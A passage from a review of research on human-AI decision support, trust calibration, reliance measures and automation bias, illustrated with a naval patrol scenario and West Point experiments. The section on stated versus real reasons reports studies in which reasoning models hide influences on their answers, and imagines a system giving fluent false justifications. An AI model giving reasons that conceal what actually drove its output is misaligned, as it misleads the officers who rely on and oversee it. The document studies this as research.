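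The questions have to be good enough to justify the interruption. Fischer and colleagues built a taxonomy of possible questions from an existing list of what users want to know about AI outputs and from Socratic questioning, a teaching method that probes assumptions, reasons and alternatives. One of their techniques turns an explanation into a question. Where ordinary software would state that speed was the most important factor, the reflection machine asks whether speed is the right thing to focus on.

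They cite an experiment in which explanations phrased as questions made people better at judging whether a conclusion followed logically. This is encouraging, though the patrol-ship officer is more likely to lack a fact than to make a faulty inference. They collected comments on their own taxonomy from two medical and three educational researchers, but leave testing its effect to later work. The design also makes the dialogue one-sided, because an officer who has a good answer to the machine's question cannot use it to correct the rating.

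### Human-AI Deliberation

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a system in which a person and an AI state their opinions, discuss where they differ, and update their views. The test task was to predict whether an American university would admit an applicant to graduate study.

Participants first enter their estimates of how much each item in the applicant's file, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers the chance of admission. The system shows its own figures beside theirs only after they have done so. If a participant puts the effect of the grades at −5 percent and the system puts it at +13, the 18-point gap exceeds the system's 15-point threshold for a conflict, and the system invites the participant to justify their figure or question its own. When the participant argues that the grades are below average, the system classifies the argument,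 looks up where the grades fall among all applicants, and passes the result to a language model, which writes the reply. The system's figures come from a small statistical model trained on synthetic applications, and the system instructs the language model to stay consistent with them.

After the discussion, the participant can change any figure, and the system revises its own with a weighted average:

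new opinion = [(1 − U) × system's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ [(1 − U) + S]

Here U is the system's uncertainty and S the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two opinions weigh the same and the system moves to +4 percent. If S is 0.2 instead, the system moves only to +8.5 percent.

The language model sets S by grading the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. An officer who says only "no radios here" could well get a lower grade than one who gives a well-constructed but mistaken argument. If the system has no uncertainty, even a perfect argument moves it only halfway toward the officer's position. Meeting halfway is reasonable when two parties disagree about how much grades should count. But whether the skiffs carry radios is a question of fact, and if they don't, their silence should not affect the rating.

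In the experiment, 153 people who had been admitted to American graduate programmes each judged four applicants. Ma and colleagues chose hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time. Forty-eight participants used the deliberation system, 51 received the AI's recommendation with a one-shot explanation, and 54 worked alone. The explanation group also made their own predictions first, so they differed from the deliberation group mainly in having no item-by-item comparison or discussion.

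| Result in Ma and colleagues' experiment | Deliberation | One-shot explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Trust in the AI, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

Each person made four decisions, so the gain in accuracy is about 0.3 more correct decisions per person. The deliberation group did not do significantly better than the people who worked alone, who needed a median of only 23 seconds. The patrol ship has only about four minutes in total.

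It is also unclear what produced the gain. An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than chance, so people lose nothing by ignoring it. Those who deliberated hardly moved towards its predictions, and some of their advantage over the explanation group may come simply from having disregarded it. However, they did not reject correct advice significantly more often, as would be expected if they had only become more suspicious of everything. Some of them (15 of the 48 participants) also noticed a real bias in the model: it added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. A navy would want an AI that is usually right, and whether deliberation would still help with one remains untested, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

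### Steering a model, and newer tests

People can also question a model without words, by changing which parts of the input it uses and seeing how its answer changes. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, tested this with a program that identifies birds by matching patches of a photograph with patches of known examples. Users could choose which squares of a seven-by-seven grid the program should use. In one case, the program mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only the body, but identified it correctly once the user included the beak.

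The 18 participants, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the program's original answer, which was wrong in about half the cases. They judged correctly 73.57 percent of the time when they could steer the program and 72.68 percent of the time when they saw a fixed explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups were less accurate when the program's answer was wrong. Participants who could steer the program rejected 59.39 percent of the wrong answers, and the others rejected 60.13 percent.

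The program's response to steering seems to have influenced people a good deal. They rejected a wrong answer 65.43 percent of the time when steering led the program to the right one, but only 52.55 percent of the time when the answer stayed the same however they steered. They apparently took the lack of change as a sign that the answer was correct. An officer could make the same mistake with a rating that stays at 70 percent whatever the system leaves out, when the real cause is a factor that nobody has thought of removing.

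The experiment is a narrow test of dialogue, though. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were mostly well centred and clearly visible, so users had little to correct. Users also could not give the program facts, such as that cardinals have thick beaks. On the patrol ship, dialogue helps mainly because the officer can add a fact.

More recent work has focused on having the AI ask the questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) included AI-generated questions among several interface designs for high-stakes decisions. The questions seem to have made the task feel simpler, perhaps by helping people focus, and did not significantly change how reliable users thought the system was. The paper still warns that users may lose trust when they examine advice critically and find that its logic conflicts with their expectations. In the deliberation experiment, where the AI deserved little trust, users'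 trust did fall.

Two studies apply conversational questioning to personal decisions. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) recruited 62 people who were making a major life decision. They wrote down their thoughts until they had nothing to add, then talked to a conversational agent. This order makes it possible to separate what the agent drew out from what they would have considered anyway. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) uses the same two phases to compare two agents. One bases its next question on the conversation so far. The other also keeps a profile of the person's thinking, and uses it to decide whether to start a new line of thought or explore an existing one further.

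Such decisions have no known correct answer, so these designs are much better for measuring how widely people think than for counting their mistakes. The participants also see no recommendation, whereas the officer sees "probably hostile" from the start. A navy could still use the same sequence and have officers record their own view of the boats before the rating appears.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

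A dialogue about reasons is worth having only if the system gives its real ones. Language models, as CSET warned, can invent justifications.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint mattered. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may not hold for current systems.

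A ship's system could pick up such a hint from its own message traffic. Suppose it rates the boats as hostile because the fleet commander called them suspicious in an earlier signal, but then writes a fluent explanation citing their speed and silence. The officer checks the speed, finds it correct, and takes the rating as independent support for the commander's suspicion, although the rating was based on that suspicion. Further questions might make matters worse, since each fluent answer makes the rating look better founded. Fischer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so a system can mislead its users even if no one designed it to manipulate them.

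Ma and colleagues reduced the danger by tying the language model to figures from the statistical model, but the way their system revises its figures is harder to defend. One participant was unsure whether the AI had changed its opinion because of his argument or because its designers had programmed it to respond to his judgements. His doubt was reasonable. His argument affected the weights, but the system then moved towards his figure by averaging, without working out what the argument implied about the applicant, so it would have moved towards a wrong figure in the same way.

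Defenders of explanation can reply that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people catch errors, even if it doesn't describe how the program reached its answer. If the program reports that the leading boat is doing 35 knots, the officer can check the speed on the radar, and the speed is relevant to the crew's intentions even if the program didn't use it in the rating. The bird experiment also supports this reply, because it suggests that an explanation that accurately describes a program's workings may still be of little help. That program bases its answers on the matches it displays, yet people accepted about four in ten of its wrong answers.

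By this standard, deliberation did fairly well, since people followed wrong advice less often and rejected right advice about as often as before. Both figures matter because an explanation that made officers reject all advice would keep them from following wrong advice, but they would also reject the right advice.

The standard works less well for the question of what would change the answer. If the program's explanation is that a radio reply would lower the rating to 54 percent, the officer cannot check this by looking at the boats, because it describes how the program behaves. The crew could test it beforehand by running recorded contacts through the program with and without a reply and checking whether the rating changes as described. If it doesn't, the explanation may cite factors that have no effect on the rating.

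An explanation that helps officers catch errors will not satisfy everyone who needs one. If the ship sinks a trawler, investigators will want to know what actually produced the rating, and for that they would need something like the traceability layer that Preece and Cerutti propose.

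## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people who deliberated with the AI trusted it less, which made sense because it was right only about half the time. If it had been right nine times in ten, the same drop in trust would have been a mistake. To judge whether officers trust a system too much or too little, a navy has to know what they expect of it, what it can do, and how they act on its advice.

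### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual definitions come from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. The officer on the patrol ship relies on the rating "probably hostile" by sending the crew to the guns. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on what it can do in the conditions at hand.

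Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors also affect reliance. An officer may trust the system but not use it because looking through binoculars is faster. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the opposite example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

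People's reported reliance on an AI can differ greatly from their actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Their reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations. A navy that surveys its officers and finds that they trust the software has therefore learned fairly little about whether they will follow its recommendations when the boats approach.

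Trust between people usually includes a belief in the other's goodwill, and some critics conclude that the word does not apply to software, which has no motives. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, hold that trust in an AI requires only positive expectations of its behaviour. They add that someone who trusts a mature system probably also trusts its supplier, which does have motives.

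Trust also needs the right cause. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation treats trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An officer who trusts the rating because the display looks modern might have the right level of trust by luck, but that trust would not fall if a software update made the ratings worse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

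Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

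An average can hide both errors. Suppose the patrol ship's system rates 95 percent of contacts correctly in open water but only 55 percent among fishing boats, and the ship spends half its time in each. An officer who expects the system to be right 75 percent of the time everywhere has the correct average, but will trust it too little in open water and too much among fishing boats.

The missing quality is what Lee and See call resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer with perfect resolution would lower the expected figure from 95 to 55 percent on reaching the fishing grounds. One who lowered it from 80 to 70 percent would have noticed the drop but greatly underestimated it.

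Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or to current conditions. With high functional specificity, the officer trusts the system's tracking of the boats, which is nearly always right, more than its assessment of what the crews intend. With high temporal specificity, the officer's trust falls when a rain squall blinds the radar and recovers when the squall passes. An officer whose trust has low specificity holds one opinion of the whole system and changes it slowly.

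Calibrated trust is harder to measure than to define, partly because a trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any obvious percentage of correct answers. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test environment that estimates the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness on the same scale, updates both estimates continuously, and subtracts trustworthiness from trust. If an officer's trust is 0.8 and the system's trustworthiness is 0.6, the gap is 0.2, which counts as overtrust if the permitted gap is 0.1. The officer then sees a warning, and the language model receives an instruction to respond accordingly. Designers can set a smaller permitted gap where the risk is higher. Trustworthiness is the difficult part to estimate, because a system that could always detect its own errors could simply correct them.

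### Comparing judgements before and after advice

Many studies measure reliance by counting how often people agree with the AI. But an officer who already thought the boats were fishermen, and then reads the AI's assessment of "probably harmless", may not have relied on it. To distinguish reliance from prior agreement, researchers have the person judge first, see the advice, and judge again. Schemmer and colleagues took this procedure from older research on human advisers and used it to define two rates.

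The first, relative AI reliance, is the proportion of cases in which the person corrects a wrong first judgement, out of those where the advice is right. The second, relative self-reliance, is the proportion in which the person keeps a right first judgement, out of those where the advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1. Neither includes cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

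Suppose an officer and the system each judge 100 contacts as hostile or harmless, and the officer then makes a final decision.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the officer did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Kept the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the system | 30 | Accepted 18 corrections | 18 |
| Only the officer | 10 | Resisted 4 errors | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Kept the shared answer | 0 |

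The first rate is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6 and the second is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The pair is right in 72 cases, compared with 60 for the officer alone and 80 for the system alone. Simple agreement would be misleading because the two had agreed from the start in 60 of the 84 cases where the officer's final answer matches the system's.

The officer switched to the system's answer in 18 of the 30 cases where it was right and in 6 of the 10 where it was wrong. Both are 60 percent, so the officer did no better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. The rate of accepting right advice (0.6) and the rate of rejecting wrong advice (0.4) add up to 1. This happens whenever a person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, and only a sum above 1 shows any ability to tell them apart.

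The same check casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation. Their 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. Without explanations, participants corrected 29.6 percent of their wrong judgements when the AI was right and kept 71.9 percent of their right ones when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they seem mostly to have stuck to their first answer.

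A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They corrected 38.9 percent of their wrong judgements and kept 69.5 percent of their right ones, which suggests they could to some extent tell the two apart, although the improvement in the correction rate was only borderline significant. Average trust in the AI was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

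Other designs improve one rate at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led to a higher first rate than feature-based explanations, but a lower second rate than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by two to four percentage points but made no real difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without).

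High rates are not always the right target, either. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors follow no pattern, nobody can spot them, and the best policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever is better on average. An officer who accepted every recommendation would be right in 80 of the 100 cases, with a first rate of 1 and a second rate of 0. How much each rate matters also depends on the mix of cases. If only the officer were right in 30 cases and only the system in 10, the same rates would give 50 + 6 + 12 = 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 the officer would get right alone.

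*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell situations apart. In the example, a rough split attributes 8 lost cases (80 − 72) to the officer not always following the better judge, and another 10 (90 − 80) to the officer being unable to tell good advice from bad. The framework also compares people's performance with a rational decision maker's expected payoff. This matters a great deal on a warship because six accepted errors could be six false alarms that waste a few minutes each or six attacks that the officer let through, and the two rates would be the same in either case.

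Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used these before-and-after rates and ten that counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they provide little evidence about trained officers.

### Ways to calibrate trust, and how they fail

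The most direct method is to show the system's confidence in each answer. This works only if about 70 percent of the answers marked "70 percent" are right, and likewise for other confidence levels. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks often fail this test. In its own study, participants' decisions to switch answers did not depend strongly on the confidence they saw.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 70 percent for one group, 60 for another and 80 for the third. Only 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. Misuse, in which people adopted wrong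 advice, was 41 percent with the overconfident AI and 28 percent with the calibrated one. The overconfident AI improved people's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 for the calibrated AI. Underconfidence did about as much harm, because people rejected good advice.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice task, but their results did not improve significantly. 74 percent now recognised the overconfidence, but participants also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. They seem to have concluded that an AI with inaccurate confidence figures must also give inaccurate answers.

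An opponent at sea can deliberately make the system's confidence figure wrong. Suppose that in peacetime, 90 of every 100 contacts that the system calls harmless with 90 percent confidence are harmless. The opponent learns that the rating depends on speed and sends attack craft in at 12 knots among the trawlers. The system still shows 90 percent because these boats resemble the harmless ones in its training data. An officer who has learned over months to trust the figure is now in more danger than one who never looked at it. Displaying how closely a contact resembles the training data would not help much, because a well-disguised boat would resemble it too.

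In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues suggest breaking uncertainty down by source and kind. The officer might then see that the radar data are inconsistent while the camera images are sound. That would help against jamming, which leaves traces in the data, but less against the slow attack craft, where every sensor reading is correct.

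Designers can also state the system's known limits beforehand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in Britain different introductions to an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for cancer. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the result a lot. Only this introduction reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance, and it did not reliably affect their ratings of the system as a whole. Participants also struggled to tell trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart, so an officer asked about all three may give the same answer each time. A list of limits can cover only those the developers have found, and the officer must recognise when one applies, which is easy for fog but not for a forged identification signal.

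A third method is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts the habit of accepting the first answer. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few interventions with a positive effect. Researchers also use this procedure to measure reliance, so people in many experiments may rely on advice more carefully than they would on a ship's bridge where the rating appears at once. Marusich and colleagues note that it helps people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. It also takes time, and an officer who has just declared the boats harmless in front of the crew may be reluctant to change that judgement.

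Feedback on outcomes should help people calibrate their trust, but they often don't get it. People in Ventura and colleagues' study did not become better calibrated over 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which diagnoses were correct. Officers often have the same problem. If the boats turn away after a warning shot, the crew may never learn whether they carried frightened fishermen or attackers who lost their nerve. Short records can also mislead. A system that is right 80 percent of the time has about a one in nine chance of getting ten contacts in a row right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), and a crew that saw this would naturally think it nearly infallible.

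Exercises can supply the missing answers, since the organisers know who was playing the attacker. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of whom are serving American officers, recommend introducing AI gradually through training and teaching personnel about human limitations as well as the machine's. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed after Boeing trusted its new flight-control software partly because earlier systems had been reliable. In Lee and See's terms, that trust lacked functional specificity, and Boeing made the error long before any pilot had to decide whether to rely on the software.

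### Repairing trust after an error

According to the research that Marusich and colleagues review, people react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes, and their trust often lags behind changes in its reliability. If the system misses one attack craft, the officer may ignore everything it reports for weeks, even its radar tracking, which was never at fault. Trust repair means bringing trust back to the level the system now warrants, which may be lower than before the error.

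Lee and See's account of trust suggests how to do this. They distinguish three bases for trust: performance (how well the system does), process (whether the way it works suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). Trust that rests on only one of these breaks easily. After the missed attack craft, a technician could therefore explain that the system had misclassified the craft as a trawler because it was moving slowly, that tracking was unaffected, and that the developers have since added a check on the boat's shape. The crew could then test the new version on recordings that include the original incident.

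Software might do part of this itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that the AI give explanations supporting its advice when the user's trust is low, in the hope that fewer people will reject good advice. It limits these explanations to moments of low trust because they can also make people over-rely on the AI. However, low trust is sometimes correct. If the opponent has found a disguise that fools the system and the developers have no remedy yet, an explanation that restores the officer's confidence does harm, even if the system was accurate last month.

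### How a system could estimate the officer's reliability

Calibration can also cover how far to trust the human. Balis and O'Neill observed in 2022 that trust in military AI went only from human to machine, and that the AI did not assess human performance. Ventura and colleagues mention newer research that considers how likely both the person and the AI are to be right in a given case. Christianson and colleagues want armed forces to monitor operators as well as their software, much as air forces continually evaluate aircrew.

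The simplest estimate comes from exercises, in which the system records the officer's first judgement of each contact before showing its own, and later compares it with the truth. Suppose the officer was right about 18 of 20 groups of small boats by day, but only 12 of 20 at night. On a real patrol, the system rates some boats as 70 percent likely to be hostile (odds of 7 to 3), but the officer thinks they are fishermen. By day, the officer has been right nine times as often as wrong, so the system divides the odds by nine and gets 7 to 27, or about 21 percent. At night, the officer has been right only 1.5 times as often as wrong, so the system divides by 1.5 and gets 7 to 4.5, or about 61 percent.

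The calculation assumes that the officer is equally good at recognising attackers and fishermen, and that the two judgements rest on different evidence, so that no evidence is counted twice. The record is also small, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 70 and 99 percent. The officer was presumably rested during the exercise, so the rate may not hold for a tired one.

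Worse, a record of past accuracy does not show what the officer knows today. An officer with a mediocre score may have learned something from the harbour master that morning. The system can probably use the estimate most safely as a reason to ask a question, such as why the officer thinks these are fishermen. Using it as a reason to discount the answer is probably the riskiest use. Officers who suspect that their promotion boards will see the scores may also stop recording honest first judgements.

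### Plans and predictions

Every measure described so far requires someone to establish the right answer eventually. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College Press, argues that this makes reliability the wrong test for much of what commanders now want from AI. Reliability, meaning accurate and repeatable results under expected conditions, suits a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can check the identification and retrain the program if it was wrong.

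A plan can't be checked this way, because it may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed despite worthless reasoning. Pfaff follows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King in separating puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, from mysteries, which have none. The location of an enemy brigade is a puzzle, but Pfaff regards what its commander will decide next week, and what to do about it, as mysteries. His second objection, drawn from John Zerilli and colleagues, is close to the lumberjack effect. A system can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it.

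Pfaff would judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings. Representational fit is how well the arrangement picks up relevant information and presents it intelligibly. Inferential fit is how plausible, coherent and useful for action its explanations are. Adaptive fit is how well it supports timely decisions and revises its picture in response to feedback. Staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift. Pfaff notes that the fit need not be perfect, just as a predator only needs to catch enough prey to survive.

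The argument is convincing for plans, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out, but it is weaker for predictions. A forecast that the enemy will attack by Friday turns out true or false by the end of that day, and over many forecasts a staff can check whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Reliability is hard to measure because wars provide few comparable cases and a correct warning may lead to reinforcements that deter the attack. It is still meaningful, and even the predator's success is measured by counting outcomes.

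Fit is also hard to measure. Pfaff offers no scale for it, and two staff officers could easily disagree about whether an explanation is plausible. Language models are good at producing plausible, coherent text, so inferential fit might favour the most fluent program. People may also judge fit by whether the machine agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which deals with personal and moral questions that may have no single correct answer, cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. A commander who already favours the bridge assault could therefore judge a plan for one to be a very good fit without examining its reasoning closely.

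Decision theory offers a firmer standard for judging the choice itself. A decision is good if it had the best expected result given what the staff knew at the time, whatever happened afterwards. If plan A had a 60 percent chance of taking the town and plan B had 40 percent, with similar losses, choosing A was right even if it failed. But someone has to estimate these probabilities, and when they depend on an enemy's decisions, the estimates may be little more than opinion.

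A staff could break a proposed plan into parts. Travel times, fuel use and the load a bridge can bear are puzzles, so the ordinary tests of reliability apply to them. The staff can log forecasts of enemy behaviour and score them later. To test the plan as a whole, it can change an assumption and see whether the recommendation changes sensibly, or have a rival team attack the plan in a wargame. To measure adaptive fit, the most useful of Pfaff's three ideas, umpires can declare the bridge destroyed during an exercise and time how long the staff and its software keep sending tanks towards it.

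## When officers rely too much or too little: the experiments

A staff shows automation bias when it keeps sending tanks towards a destroyed bridge because its software still shows the bridge standing. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

American air defence crews have relied both too much and too little on automation, with deadly results. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat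 system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### What pushes an officer each way

An officer can rely on a system too much and then too little in a single watch. Suppose a patrol ship's system misidentifies a trawler as an attack craft at dawn, and the tired officer sends the crew to the guns without checking through binoculars. In daylight, the officer sees fishermen hauling in nets. At noon the officer, now fed up with the system, dismisses a correct warning.

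Automation bias can also lead officers to miss something. When an officer overlooks a boat because the system never flagged it, researchers call this an error of omission. They call acting on the system's wrong advice an error of commission.

The same officer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting wrong advice when overworked and rejecting right advice at another moment when annoyed. Kahn and colleagues assume that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, which would follow if an officer had one fixed attitude to the machine.

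The best-known causes of automation bias are workload and time pressure, which leave people little attention for checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that people are also tempted to hand over their judgement to systems that lighten mental work. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

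A recent visible error makes people rely on a machine less, since failures affect their trust more than successes do. According to earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn, people who doubt their own ability tend to rely on the machine, and some blame themselves for a poor system's mistakes and keep using it.

Soldiers may have an additional motive to rely too much on AI. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that they may shift responsibility onto a system that sounds authoritative, and the Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry that people who can blame a machine will take less care. Both are plausible arguments rather than measurements.

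### Friend or enemy: the test of 2022

Horowitz and Kahn ran the first large experiment on these questions with a military task, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer each.

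After the participant gave a first answer, a supposed team member usually offered an identification, and the participant could then change the answer or keep it. In the other rounds, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

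Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to be the easiest to sway, because they may overestimate their knowledge (the Dunning-Kruger effect). They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it and people who know a lot to recognise its limits. They combined quiz answers, exposure to AI and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top.

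The decline at the highest scores is based on few participants. The index reached 0.86, but about three quarters of the scores were below 0.32, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully. The differences are also small, at most nine percentage points.

Skill at the task had an effect of similar size. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got none right. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about 3.5. Those rounds gave participants less time, hid more features and always came last, so haste, poor visibility or fatigue could explain the increase.

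The main weakness of these figures is that they include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who switches 25 percent of the time may be gullible, or may be accepting good corrections that others refuse. Another result does separate good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was higher for those with more AI background, rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped them choose which advice to take.

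### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 students in a compulsory international relations course and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. Of these, 236 finished, taking a median of 12 minutes. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

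The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result in Kahn and colleagues' comparison | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
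| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser had extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. The difference remains in the third row, where the estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The public got only 52 percent right in practice, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so many of them may not have understood the task or tried very hard. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but cannot fully correct for inattention.

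None of the other factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is surprising, since the cadets knew far more about AI. Fourteen percent of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28 percent in the original survey. If knowledge of AI protected people, the better-informed members of each group should have made fewer errors, but the analysis shows no sign of that. It tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one from 2022. Still, something other than knowledge of AI may explain the cadets' result.

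They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting (79.5 percent against 61.6, counting those who agreed minus those who disagreed). But on balance they rejected the claim that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public accepted it.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. They describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds overall, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have had AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

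If the advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, cadets received right advice in about 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If the cadets were right as often as in practice, they needed correcting in only about 60 of those 258 rounds. So in most of the 229 cases, the cadet probably already had the right answer and kept it, which is not aversion. Schemmer and colleagues' reliance rates avoid this problem by excluding cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

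The same problem affects the automation-bias figures, but there it probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. In some rounds with wrong advice, people must have already made the same mistake, so they had no right answer to abandon. The cadets' first answers seem to have been right more often, which gave them more chances to be misled, yet they still followed wrong advice less.

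In the earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary citizens by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Two of the same researchers have now found a military group that behaves very differently, so results from the public may not reliably predict how officers behave.

### Officers and decisions to kill

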